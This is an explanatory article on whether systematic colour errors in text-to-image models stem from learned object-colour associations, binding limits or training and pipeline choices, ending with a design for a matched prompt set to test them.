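# Do systematic colour errors in text-to-image models reveal bias, and how can one test for it?

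## What the colour errors look like, and what "bias" can mean

Text-to-image models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The picture can look like a photograph and still not match the prompt, and colour is a common mismatch. Suppose a user asks for "a blue banana beside a yellow car" and gets a yellow banana beside a yellow car. The user rewords the prompt as "a banana that is blue, next to a yellow car", then as "a yellow car and a banana painted bright blue", but the banana is yellow each time. Two explanations fit all three pictures. One is that the model is biased, because its training images contained so many yellow bananas that the word "banana" now leads it to produce yellow ones. The other is that the model cannot keep two colours attached to two objects, whatever the objects are, and gave the car's yellow to the banana as well.

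This case is hypothetical, but similar ones have been documented. *TIAM* (2024), which introduces a metric for how well images match prompts, includes an example from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open model. The prompt "a photo of a blue cat and a yellow car" produced a yellow cat and a blue car. Newer models still make such errors, but less often.

### How a text-to-image model works

Many text-to-image models, including most of the open ones, are diffusion models. In these models, a neural network called a text encoder converts the prompt into one list of numbers per token (a word or part of a word). Early versions of Stable Diffusion used an encoder named CLIP. Later systems such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 added a larger one, T5, and some recent models, such as Qwen-Image, use a full language model as the encoder, as *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation*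 (2026) describes.

The program then generates a grid of random numbers, the noise that it will turn into the image. The seed determines this noise, so the same seed always gives the same starting point. In current systems the grid is a latent, a compressed code that a separate decoder can later expand into pixels. Working on the compressed code saves a good deal of computing, as *Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains.

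A second network cleans up the grid over many steps. Shomer Chai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Color Bind*, write the process as a sequence Z_T, Z_(T−1), …, Z_0. At each step the network receives the current grid Z_t, the step number t and the prompt P, and it outputs an estimate ε(Z_t, t, P) of the noise still in the grid. The program removes part of that noise and feeds the result back into the network. After the last step the decoder turns Z_0 into the picture. Guidance, a setting that users can often adjust, makes the model follow the prompt more closely but makes the pictures somewhat less varied and natural.

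The text steers all this through attention, which lets each location in the grid draw on the tokens of the prompt, some more heavily than others. For the picture to come out right, the region that becomes the banana has to draw on "blue" and the region that becomes the car on "yellow". The model has to learn this matching, which researchers call binding, and can get it wrong. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of the steps matters too, because the early ones settle the layout and broad structure, which later ones cannot revise. Given "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the model it examined had added a night sky and a moon within the first steps, and the influence of "midday" came too late to remove them.

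The other large family is autoregressive models, which treat an image as a sequence of tokens and predict them one after another, much as a chatbot produces text. The idea goes back to the first DALL-E, and several leading commercial systems have returned to it. The programmer Simon Willison relayed on his blog the finding that OpenAI's gpt-image-1 and Google's Nano Banana both work this way, with Nano Banana using 1,290 tokens per image. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes its image models as built on Gemini, the company's general-purpose model. There are also hybrids. Transfusion, which *Mural* (2026) reviews, runs diffusion inside the same network that predicts text.

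A commercial product usually adds steps before and after the image model runs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a thinking mode adds reasoning and web search to image generation, so the final instruction may differ from what the user typed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes policy checks on the prompt before generation and on the finished picture. Testing colours through a chat window therefore tests the whole pipeline, and a wrong colour may come from a step other than the image model.

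### Kinds of colour failure

For the prompt "a blue banana beside a yellow car", the errors look like this:

| Failure | What the picture shows |
|---|---|
| Typical colour kept | The banana has its usual yellow |
| Leakage | The car's yellow is on the banana, or the banana's blue is on the car or the road |
| Swap | The banana is yellow and the car is blue |
| Wrong shade | The banana is turquoise or navy instead of a plain blue |
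| Colour cast | The whole picture, white walls included, has a tint |

The top two rows can describe the same picture. A yellow banana beside a yellow car may have kept its typical colour or taken the car's, and the image alone can't show which. Published test prompts can have the same ambiguity. *FineGRAIN* (2025), a catalogue of failure modes, illustrates faulty colour binding with a request for a red sheep driving a white car. A white sheep would fit either explanation, because white is both the usual colour of sheep and the colour requested for the car.

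Shomer Chai and colleagues avoided the problem by removing objects with a strong colour of their own, such as bananas, from their benchmark. They counted a colour as correct if it lay within a distance of 10 from the target in CIELAB, a colour space built to match human vision. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an accuracy of 0.61 for single objects, 0.33 for two objects in similar colours, and 0.26 for two in clearly different colours. The accuracy of FLUX, a newer model, declined much less, from 0.56 to 0.54 and 0.49.

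They then rescored the images, counting an object as correct if it had either of the two requested colours. Accuracy for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the clearly different pairs rose from 0.26 to 0.5, so swaps and leakage between the objects account for roughly a third of its failures there. Since these objects had no strong typical colour, the result is good evidence that binding can fail without a bias towards typical colours. It does not show that binding failures also explain colour errors on objects that do have a strong typical colour, such as bananas.

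These errors persist in models newer than those in that benchmark. *Draw and Tell* (2026) compares a new training method with a control on two such models and examines the cases where an automatic scorer accepted only one of the two images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, 35 of the control's rejected images had a wrong colour, and in 13 of those one object had the colour requested for the other. Another 12 lacked an object. On FLUX.2 klein the figures were 31, 17 and 16. These counts show a mixture of missing objects, misplaced colours and colours that the prompt didn't request. They are not failure rates, because the comparison leaves out every prompt on which both versions succeeded or both failed.

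When a colour leaks from one object in an image, it often spreads to the surroundings rather than to the other object. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the internal workings of diffusion models, strengthened a model's features for "red" while it drew a red object and a blue one. Over 16 prompts with five seeds each, the blue object turned red in 25% of the images and the surroundings did in 62.5%. Such an intervention gives little evidence of how often colours leak without it, but a tester who checks only the two named objects would miss leaks into the surroundings, which were more common here.

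Wrong shades partly reflect how well a model handles particular colour names. *GenColorBench* (2025) tests more than 400 colours with 44,000 prompts, and models differ in which colour-naming systems they render well. A model may render "blue" reliably but "cornflower blue" poorly. A colour cast, by contrast, affects the whole image. Pictures from gpt-image-1 often had a yellow tint, which would make even a correctly blue banana measure as somewhat green.

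### Three senses of "bias"

In statistics, the word "bias" implies no blame. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrast bias, which distorts results systematically, with random error, which may distort any one result but balances out on average. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, likewise defines statistical bias as a "consistent numerical offset in an estimate" from the true value. One could test for this by generating the banana from a hundred seeds. If the wrong colours are spread across green, purple and grey, the error is largely random, but if most are yellow, it is bias in the statistical sense, whatever the cause.

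"Bias" can also refer to a cause of the model's output, namely an association between an object and a colour that the model learned from its training data. Huberman and colleagues use the word this way when they describe "distributional biases" in diffusion models, which almost always add water to a picture of a duck and place a polar bear in snow. Such associations are mostly useful. A user who types "a banana" without naming a colour expects a yellow one, and ISO/IEC describe the knowledge in an AI system as statistical correlations from its training data. The associations cause errors when the prompt contradicts them. Asked for "a woman writing with a dart", the model that Huberman and colleagues tested drew her with a pen.

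Social bias concerns people. Schwartz and colleagues describe systemic bias as the result of institutional practices that favour some social groups and disadvantage others, with or without conscious prejudice. ISO/IEC prefer the word "unfairness" for effects on society and list stereotyping as one form of it. In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 papers on gender, skin tone and culture and found that their definitions of bias varied. They want any definition to be based on a harm, either in how pictures represent a group or in what its members receive as a result.

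A failure can be bias in one of these senses and not in the others. The banana that always comes out yellow is a systematic error and perhaps a learned association, but it disadvantages nobody. ISO/IEC give a similar example of a self-driving car's vision system that regularly mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants, which does no harm as long as the car avoids both equally. A yellow cast over every image is also a systematic error, but it doesn't link yellow to any particular object. A yellow banana generated from the plain prompt "a banana" shows a learned association but is not an error. A prompt for "a person" leaves skin colour open, so every image can satisfy it while the set as a whole repeats a stereotype.

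In NIST's usage, the sources of statistical bias include the case where an algorithm, trained on one type of data, "cannot extrapolate beyond those data" (Schwartz et al.). On that reading, a model that fails on blue bananas because its training images contained none is both biased and incapable, so asking whether the failure is bias or inability is muddled. A test should address the narrower question of whether the failure comes from a learned association that pulls the banana towards yellow or from a capability limit, meaning that the model cannot carry out the instruction whichever colours or objects are involved.

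### What a model can do and what it does when prompted

Saying that a model cannot produce a colour is a stronger claim than saying that it did not. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is using it on a given occasion. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with a bilingual person who normally speaks one language and uses the other only when the situation requires it. They then apply the distinction to image models with a formal definition. A concept is one dimension along which images vary, such as shape, size or colour. A model has the capability to alter a concept if, for any class of images it saw in training, it can produce the class that differs in that concept. For example, a model trained on blue circles has the capability to alter colour if it can produce red or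 green ones. The definition doesn't specify how to get the model to do this, and an ordinary prompt is only one way.

Park and colleagues trained small diffusion models on 32-by-32-pixel images of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each class. They then requested small blue circles, which the training data had left out. For part of the training, the output resembled one of the familiar classes. Well before the ordinary input produced small blue circles, the researchers could get them by changing the models' internal representations directly. The models were therefore already able to produce small blue circles while still making consistent errors toward their training data. These are toy images, and the researchers hypothesize that the finding extends to large models.

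Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability that an ordinary prompt does not bring out. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that better prompts, steering of the internal representations and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can each expose a different part of what a language model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that some further way to improve a model's score will always exist, so how much effort is enough remains an open question. Enough fine-tuning on pictures of blue bananas might also teach the model something it could not do before, instead of revealing an existing ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability describes only a test configuration if it omits the elicitation method. After the original request and two rewordings, our user knows only that three prompts failed on one system with one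 set of settings.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability differently, as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. On this view, one wrong answer doesn't prove a weakness, but repeated failure under the same conditions does. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to fix, and a good reason not to judge a model on one image. It is less helpful with the banana, because it doesn't distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one.

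Stability alone cannot separate the two explanations, and a line of probability theory shows why. Let A stand for a learned association, L for a capability limit, and E for the evidence, a yellow banana after every rewording. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | E) / P(L | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | L)] × [P(A) / P(L)]

The left side is the odds between the explanations after seeing the pictures, and the last factor is the odds beforehand. The pictures change the odds only through the ratio in the middle. If a strong association would nearly always give a yellow banana, and a model that cannot keep the car's colour off the banana would nearly always give one too, that ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A hundred rewordings of the prompt that keep the car yellow therefore do little more than two to distinguish the explanations. Changing the car to green might help, because a banana that took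 its colour from the car would then turn green. Both explanations can also apply at once, as when a model that binds colours poorly falls back on the usual colour.

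## The rival explanations and what each predicts

If a model keeps drawing a banana yellow when the prompt asks for another colour, the error has at least three possible explanations. It may reflect a binding limit, which is one kind of capability limit, or a learned association between bananas and yellow. It may also come from how developers trained the model or from the product they built around it, and have little to do with bananas or binding.

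### The binding limit

The most precise version of this explanation concerns CLIP, whose text encoder was used in early Stable Diffusion. CLIP has one network for images and one for captions. Each turns its input into a single vector (a list of numbers) scaled to length 1, and the dot product of the two vectors measures how well the caption fits the image. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no space of this kind can represent both what an image contains and which attribute belongs to which object. Below, i(x) is the vector of an image of object x, and t(a) is the vector of the colour word a.

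The argument starts with an image of two objects, x and y. Its vector should be close to those of x and y alone and far from those of all other objects. If the vectors of all the objects roughly cancel out when added together, as random directions in a high-dimensional space do, the best position is halfway between the two:

i(x, y) = [i(x) + i(y)] / ‖i(x) + i(y)‖

Next comes colour. A red car is still mostly a car, so its vector should stay near the car's and move slightly towards the word "red". For object x in colour a,

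i(x_a) = (1 − δ) i(x) + p t(a)

where δ is a small number and p takes whatever value keeps the length at 1. That value depends only on δ and on the angle between i(x) and t(a). Kang and colleagues choose objects with the same relation to each colour, such as a car and a ball with red and black, so p is the same for both objects in colour a. In colour b the two share another value, q.

The halfway rule then combines the two coloured objects:

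i(x_a, y_b) ∝ (1 − δ)[i(x) + i(y)] + p t(a) + q t(b)

Swapping the colours gives the same sum, so the vector records a car, a ball, red and black, but not which colour goes with which object.

The proof needs several assumptions. It places a two-object image at the single best position, although many positions meet the requirement that the image lie closer to its own objects than to others. It also assumes that colour moves every object in the direction of the colour word, although adding random noise to that movement made almost no difference in simulations. Finally, it assumes that the objects are neutral towards the colours. Kang and colleagues note that the representative image of an object shows its typical attributes, so the vector for a banana already lies nearer to "yellow" than the vector for a car does, and p is smaller for the banana. With δ = 0.05, for instance, raising the dot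 product between object and colour from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers p from about 0.18 to 0.14. The two arrangements of colours would then have slightly different vectors, so the proof strictly covers mugs and boxes but not bananas.

Its conclusion is also too strong. In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) reformulated the requirements and showed that a suitable set of vectors can meet all of them. Vectors with 512 dimensions, the size used in a common CLIP model, can represent scenes of up to 256 objects. CLIP's failure must therefore have another cause, and Lo traces it largely to training. CLIP learns to score the right caption for an image above the captions of other images, which almost never contain the same words with the colours swapped. Lo proves that ignoring how words are paired raises the training loss by at most (π + π′) log 2, plus a term that is tiny when captions with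 different words are easy to tell apart. Here π is the share of comparisons that deliberately use a swapped caption, and π′ is the share in which a caption with the same words turns up by chance. If π and π′ together came to one comparison in a million, correct binding would lower the loss by less than 0.000001 plus that tiny term.

Lo also measured how far apart 18 text encoders place two captions that differ only by a colour swap. On average, the distance was 25–35% of the maximum possible given how closely each encoder groups captions made of the same words, so every encoder could have separated the captions further. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on swapped captions, had the highest percentage.

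Experiments support the view that binding is learnable. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes and tested them on scenes made only of attribute combinations absent from the training data. With 125,000 possible combinations, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training went from 30% to 40%. With only 400 possible combinations, the encoders needed to see about half of them. The successful encoders multiplied attributes as well as adding them, which distinguishes a red car and a black ball from a black car and a red ball. Adding alone gives the same total for both scenes because they contain the same four attributes.

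The original CLIP may even encode which colour belongs to which object, though it seems not to. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, first confirmed the failure. Given an image and two captions with the colours swapped, CLIP chose the right caption 50–56% of the time, depending on the dataset, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained simple linear classifiers to read the colour of a particular object from the caption's vector alone. On scenes of simple shapes in eight colours, the classifiers were right essentially every time, even on pairings they had not seen. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same test still gave 85% on text encoders deliberately trained to ignore pairings. But the gap suggests that much of the problem lies in matching text to images, not in reading the text.

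That distinction matters for image generation because generators use CLIP in different ways. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 generated pictures from a single CLIP vector, so the argument applies to it almost directly. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), which introduced the system, reports that it confused the colours of two cubes more than the comparable GLIDE model did, and that its developers suspected the CLIP vector was the cause. Stable Diffusion instead receives one vector per token, and never compares a finished image with a caption by dot product. Those vectors still seem to cause some of the errors. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) reports that adjusting them made Stable Diffusion 1.4 put attributes on the right objects more often.

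The proof leaves the question open for models with other encoders. T5, which FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use, and other language models trained only on text have no shared image-text space for the argument to apply to. Even a perfect encoder would not guarantee correct colours, because attention still has to deliver each colour to the right region of the picture. FLUX still lost some accuracy on two coloured objects in the benchmark by Shomer Chai and colleagues. In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey mainly of negation, counting and spatial relations, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue that attention is poorly suited to strict logical rules because it works with continuous weights. They show gpt-image-1 and two competitors failing to bind attributes, but in crowded scenes with many requirements, so these failures are weak evidence about a prompt with just a banana and a car.

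According to the strongest form of the binding explanation, the model loses the link between colour and object somewhere between the prompt and the picture, for mugs as well as bananas. This form of the explanation does not depend on CLIP.

### The pull of the usual colour

A model could also connect "blue" to the banana and still draw a yellow one. Ni, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this "prior dominance" in *RADIANCE*. A combination can be almost absent from the training data even when both of its parts are common, and the model then draws something closer to the familiar version. For example, a model asked for "a thorny dolphin" may leave out the thorns even if it can draw thorns and dolphins separately. Their examples are mostly shapes and textures, but the same reasoning applies to colour.

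Bayes' rule turns this into numbers. The probability of an image x given a prompt P is proportional to the image's prior probability, p(x), times the evidence that the prompt provides for it, p(P | x). Guidance raises the evidence to a power w:

p_w(x | P) ∝ p(x) × p(P | x)^w

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to do this with the diffusion model alone. They blanked the prompt at random during training, so that one network learned to estimate the noise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation, the program computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

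ε_guided = ε(Z_t, t, ∅) + w [ε(Z_t, t, P) − ε(Z_t, t, ∅)]

where ∅ is the empty prompt. At w = 1 only the prompted estimate remains, which means no extra guidance. Conventions differ, and a tester who compares settings across papers has to check them. Ho and Salimans count from zero, so their w = 0 is w = 1 here.

Suppose that, of the banana images a model would produce without a prompt, 95% are yellow, 4.9% green and 0.1% blue. Suppose also that the prompt "a blue banana" favours a blue banana over either of the others by 100 to 1. At w = 1, blue has a weight of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, while yellow and green keep 0.95 and 0.049. Blue bananas therefore make up 0.1 / 1.099, or about 9% of the pictures, and yellow ones 86%. At w = 2, the weight of blue becomes 0.001 × 100² = 10, and its share rises to 10 / 10.999, or about 91%. The model correctly linked "blue" to the banana, and equally strongly,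 in both cases, but at w = 1 the prior outweighed this strong evidence.

The 100 to 1 figure has to cover the whole prompt, including the noun. If "banana" fits a yellow banana five times better than a blue one, the net advantage of blue drops to 20 to 1, and the share of blue bananas drops to 2% at w = 1 and 29% at w = 2. Guidance amplifies the effect of the noun as well as the adjective, so it can also strengthen the pull towards a typical banana.

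Real samplers follow the formula only roughly. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) derives the distribution that deterministic guided sampling produces, which is the formula's distribution times a correction. The correction makes an image less likely if its path through the sampling steps crosses regions where the prompted and unprompted estimates disagree strongly. *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple one-dimensional example in which a guided sampler keeps producing a group of outcomes that the formula would remove. Some yellow bananas might survive in the same way. The 9% and 91% illustrate the direction of the effect but don't predict the percentages for any real model.

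Stronger guidance also has drawbacks. Metzer and colleagues prove that every gain in fit to the prompt moves the images further from what the model would produce for that prompt without guidance, and that each further gain moves them more than the last. They measure fit by the model's own estimate of how well image and prompt match. If that estimate assigns colours to the wrong objects, guidance reinforces the mistake. Guidance can also oversaturate colours, as Jiang and Ma note, so a banana at high guidance may have the right hue but be too vivid to count as the requested shade.

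### Training recipes and product pipelines

Early versions of Stable Diffusion had trouble with black and white for a reason unrelated to any object. A diffusion model learns by removing noise added to training images. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) discovered in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* that even the noisiest images in Stable Diffusion's training kept a trace of the original. *One More Step* (2023) reports that the original image still had about 6.8% of its amplitude at the last of 1,000 noise levels. This trace revealed the picture's average colour, and the network came to rely on it. Generation starts from pure noise, which has a medium average, so the finished pictures had medium brightness whatever the prompt. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) reports the same flaw in SDXL, a larger successor.

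Lin and colleagues corrected the noise schedule so that training included pure noise. A simpler remedy, called offset noise, is to fine-tune the model on noise that lightens or darkens the whole image. An uncorrected model can fail to draw a black banana on a black table because it cannot make the whole picture dark enough, and it would fail to draw a black mug on the same table for the same reason.

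Vividness is a more current problem. Developers often fine-tune image models against a reward model, a network that scores pictures as human raters would. *Too Vivid to Be Real?* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that both human ratings and the metrics trained on them often favour exaggerated saturation and contrast, and that models produce overly vivid pictures even when the prompt asks for realism. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) documents an extreme case in which the score from a reward model called HPSv2 kept rising during training while, from about step 160, the pictures became severely oversaturated. The direction of the shift depends on the reward model. In a study of inpainting, which fills in missing parts of an image, *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to vivid colours and another reward model, PickScore, to muted ones. Either preference could shift a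 dusty blue to the wrong shade, but neither would explain why a model makes a banana yellow.

An unfamiliar colour word could cause the error. If "zaffre" (a deep blue) was very rare in the training captions, the model may have learned almost nothing about which colour it means, and will draw a "zaffre banana" as if the prompt had named no colour. One can test this by asking for a zaffre mug and then a blue banana. If the mug comes out the wrong colour but the banana comes out blue, the unfamiliar word caused the error.

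In a chat product, a step before image generation, such as OpenAI's thinking mode, may change the prompt. It might drop "blue", or expand the prompt into a paragraph about a ripe banana on a sunny road. It might also turn three different wordings into nearly the same text. Our user, who saw the same error after every rewording, would then have tested nearly the same prompt three times. Such an error can look stable but disappear when the tester sends the original prompt directly to the image model.

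### What happens when the colour word gets lost

In the formula, the binding limit and the learned association are separate faults. A binding failure damages the evidence, p(P | x), while a strong association is part of the prior, p(x). But the picture depends only on the product of the two. The table below holds the invented model's prior fixed and varies what the prompt contributes for the banana.

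| Evidence that reaches the banana | Blue bananas at w = 1 | At w = 2 | At w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue", 100 to 1 | 9% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| "Blue", only 2 to 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 3% |
| No colour at all | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The car's "yellow", 100 to 1 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

If the colour word gets lost, the evidence is 1 to 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. The banana then comes out yellow 95% of the time at every level of guidance, just as it would for the prompt "a banana". The cause is a binding failure, but a tester who looks only at the pictures could easily conclude that the association overrode the prompt.

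The same mechanism can make errors look directional. Suppose a model loses all colour words, and the tester asks for a blue banana and then for a yellow one. Both prompts mostly produce yellow bananas, so the first usually fails and the second usually seems to succeed. The lean towards yellow shows that the model has learned to associate bananas with yellow, but not that this association caused the failure. The model might have drawn a blue banana if it had applied the word "blue" to it.

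Objects without a typical colour, such as mugs, help distinguish these explanations. If the model loses the mug's colour word, the mug will come out white, red or green, so a wrong colour that appears nowhere in the prompt is a sign that the word was lost. If the mug instead takes the colour requested for the box beside it, the model applied that colour word to the wrong object. Asking for the banana alone is another check, because there is no second object whose colour it could take.

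The prior and the evidence are harder to separate in practice, because the model learns both from the same data. If captions in the training set hardly ever mention blue bananas, the prior for them is low, and the model may also have learned little about how a blue banana should look. That could produce the 2 to 1 ratio in the table. Guidance would have to reach about w = 10 before blue bananas became as common as the others, and guidance that strong might badly degrade the pictures. Such a model still differs from one that confuses the colours of a mug and a box.

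### Predictions to test

In theory, raising the guidance weight w is a good way to tell the explanations apart. If yellow bananas result from the prior, they should become rarer as w rises. If they result from a lost colour word, they should not become rarer, and if the model gave the banana the car's colour, they should become more common. But many commercial products do not let users change w, and real samplers depart from the formula.

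Comparing old models with new ones is less informative, because either explanation could account for fewer errors in the new ones. Better encoders and training should reduce binding errors on all objects, including mugs. But they may also strengthen the effect of the word "blue" in the prompt enough to override a colour association that hasn't weakened.

Each prediction below assumes that only one explanation applies, though several may apply to a real model at once. A swapped pair means the two prompts "a blue banana beside a yellow car" and "a yellow banana beside a blue car".

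| Test | Binding limit | Learned association | Training recipe or pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped pairs | Colours go astray in both versions, but lost words still leave the banana yellow | The version with the blue banana fails far more often, and the banana turns yellow | The same shade, word or brightness fails in both versions |
| Objects without a typical colour | Errors continue, as swaps, leaks or colours nobody requested | Errors mostly disappear | Errors continue for the affected shades or words |
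| Rewording | Helps if it ties each colour more clearly to its object | Helps only if it makes the evidence for the colour stronger | A more common colour name may help; a rewriting stage may cancel the change |
| Stronger guidance | No help if the word is lost; worse if it went to the wrong object | More bananas in the requested colour | Often more saturated colours; no help with a word the model never learned |
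| Newer models | Fewer errors on all objects | The lean towards yellow may shrink but should outlast errors on neutral objects | Errors appear or vanish when developers change the recipe or the product |

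## Building the prompt set and generating the images

Testing most of these predictions requires comparing two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which object is blue. A random collection of colour prompts contains few such pairs, so a tester has to plan the prompts in matched groups. The tester should do this before seeing any images, because it is easy to find a reason afterwards to drop a prompt whose results are inconvenient.

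### What the prompts should vary

The simplest prompts, such as "a photo of a banana", have no colour word. The resulting images show whether this particular model favours yellow bananas and how strongly. Measuring these defaults is more reliable than guessing them, since a model might draw most boxes as brown cardboard even though a box seems to have no typical colour. The defaults also help explain errors. If mugs usually come out white when the prompt names no colour, a white mug in response to "a blue mug" suggests that the word "blue" had no effect.

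Each object should also appear alone in each colour. If the banana comes out blue on its own but yellow beside a mug, the mug is affecting the banana's colour. Models can also get the colour of a single object wrong. In the experiments in *TIAM*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the right object for 95% of single-object prompts, but only about 45% of those objects had the requested colour. Six models had more difficulty recolouring giraffes, elephants and zebras than cars and refrigerators, which come in many colours. That fits a learned association between objects and their usual colours, but the comparison covers only five objects, and animals differ from machines in other ways too.

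Counterfactual prompts should be compared with ordinary prompts that use the same words. For example, "a red banana" and "a yellow strawberry" describe unusual colours, but swapping the colours makes both prompts ordinary. A model that handles the word "red" badly should fail on the red strawberry as well as the red banana. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) applies a similar contrast to diffusion classifiers, which use an image generator to judge which caption fits a picture. The study compares fruit in natural colours with pictures of orange strawberries and purple bananas. In one example, the model's error fell on the correct object, a carrot, only when the colours were unnatural, and the study attributes the confusion to learned pairings of object and colour. The same comparison applies to image generation, although that is a different task from recognising a picture.

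Two-object prompts should come in pairs, with the colours swapped between the objects. Both versions contain the same words, so an unfamiliar colour name can't explain a difference between their results. If both objects are neutral, neither version should be much harder than the other.

The second object's colour also needs to vary, because a yellow banana beside a red mug can't have taken its yellow from the mug. The prompts should include both similar and dissimilar colour pairs, because they may cause different kinds of confusion. *Paint-Anything* (2026) describes CompColor, a benchmark by Shomer Chai and colleagues that separates close pairs, such as sky-blue and light-cyan, from distant ones.

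Rewording a prompt should not change what it requests. "A banana painted blue" adds paint and "a blue toy banana" replaces the fruit with a toy, and either may be easier to draw than a blue fruit. The order of the objects also matters. In *TIAM*'s tests, the object named first appeared more often than the second and, when it appeared, was more likely to have its requested colour. If the banana always came first and the neutral object second, this advantage could hide a real tendency towards yellow.

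Finally, every prompt should ask for the same style of image, because style may affect the colours a model produces. Photographs of blue bananas, for example, are presumably rarer than drawings of them. The prompts in *TIAM* all begin with "a photo of" because the software that located the objects was trained on photographs.

### An example set

The set below has four objects and four colours. The banana and the strawberry have strong typical colours, yellow and red, while the book and the mug come in many colours. Every prompt begins with "a photo of".

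| Group | Prompts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No colour word | a banana; a strawberry; a book; a mug | 4 |
| One object | a yellow banana; a red banana; a blue banana; a purple banana; a yellow strawberry; a red strawberry; a blue strawberry; a purple strawberry; a yellow book; a red book; a blue book; a purple book; a yellow mug; a red mug; a blue mug; a purple mug | 16 |
| Banana and mug | a yellow banana and a blue mug; a blue banana and a yellow mug; a red banana and a blue mug; a blue banana and a red mug; a purple banana and a blue mug; a blue banana and a purple mug | 6 |
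| Strawberry and mug | a yellow strawberry and a blue mug; a blue strawberry and a yellow mug; a red strawberry and a blue mug; a blue strawberry and a red mug; a purple strawberry and a blue mug; a blue strawberry and a purple mug | 6 |
| Book and mug | a yellow book and a blue mug; a blue book and a yellow mug; a red book and a blue mug; a blue book and a red mug; a purple book and a blue mug; a blue book and a purple mug | 6 |
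| Reworded | a blue mug and a yellow banana; a yellow mug and a blue banana; a banana that is yellow and a mug that is blue; a banana that is blue and a mug that is yellow; a blue mug and a yellow book; a yellow mug and a blue book; a book that is yellow and a mug that is blue; a book that is blue and a mug that is yellow | 8 |

That makes 46 prompts. Using every possible pair of objects and colours would take many more. *TIAM* gives a formula for prompts in which N objects each have a colour and nothing repeats. With |O| objects and |A| colours to choose from, the number is

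|O|! |A|! / [(|O| − N)! (|A| − N)!]

Four objects, four colours and N = 2 give 144 prompts. The example set uses 22 of them, including four of the reworded prompts, and omits less informative ones, such as a banana beside a strawberry, where both objects have a typical colour.

Bananas are typically yellow and strawberries red, so each colour is typical of only one of the two fruits. Some prompts give the mug the fruit's typical colour, as in "a blue banana and a yellow mug" and "a blue strawberry and a red mug". If each fruit appears in its typical colour even when the prompt doesn't mention that colour, neither leakage from the mug nor a general preference for yellow can explain it. If bananas turn yellow mainly when the mug should be yellow, leakage or a swap is more likely.

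The book serves as a comparison for the fruits. It takes the same place in the sentence and is paired with the same mug in the same colours, so a model that merely binds colours badly should have trouble with it too. A bowl would be a worse choice because it may be harder for models to draw alongside a mug. *TIAM* found that models had more difficulty drawing two objects of the same broad class together, especially two animals or two vehicles. Purple and blue are the only similar pair of colours in the set.

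The set is small enough to run on one model in an afternoon, but its only objects with a typical colour are bananas and strawberries, so it can show a problem only with those two. A claim about typical colours in general would need perhaps twenty such objects, each paired with a neutral object of similar size and shape.

### What existing prompt sets leave out

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) was for some years the standard test of whether images match their prompts. Its 553 prompts come from templates filled at random from 80 kinds of object and 11 basic colours. Of these, 94 ask for one coloured object and 100 for two objects in different colours. These were enough to show that two colours are much harder than one, as Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded on 85% of images for the one-colour prompts but on 17% for the two-colour prompts.

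However, random filling produces no swapped pairs and doesn't pair any object with every colour. It also produces many scenes that hardly exist. As a baseline, Ghosh and colleagues used CLIP to find existing pictures in LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web. The pictures matched 62% of the time for one-colour prompts and never for two-colour ones. CLIP's trouble with binding could explain some of these failures, so the collection may still have held suitable pictures. But the result suggests that the two-colour prompts test rare combinations as well as binding, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

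GenEval is also too easy now. *RAISE* (2026) reports that its automatic prompt-refinement system scores 98% on the one-colour prompts. When *EPIC* (2026) audited 227 images that GenEval's scorer had rejected, GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them, so many of the remaining failures at such high scores may be scoring errors. Recent work has begun to use GenEval2, a harder successor with 800 prompts. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) runs it with a fixed seed assignment for each prompt.

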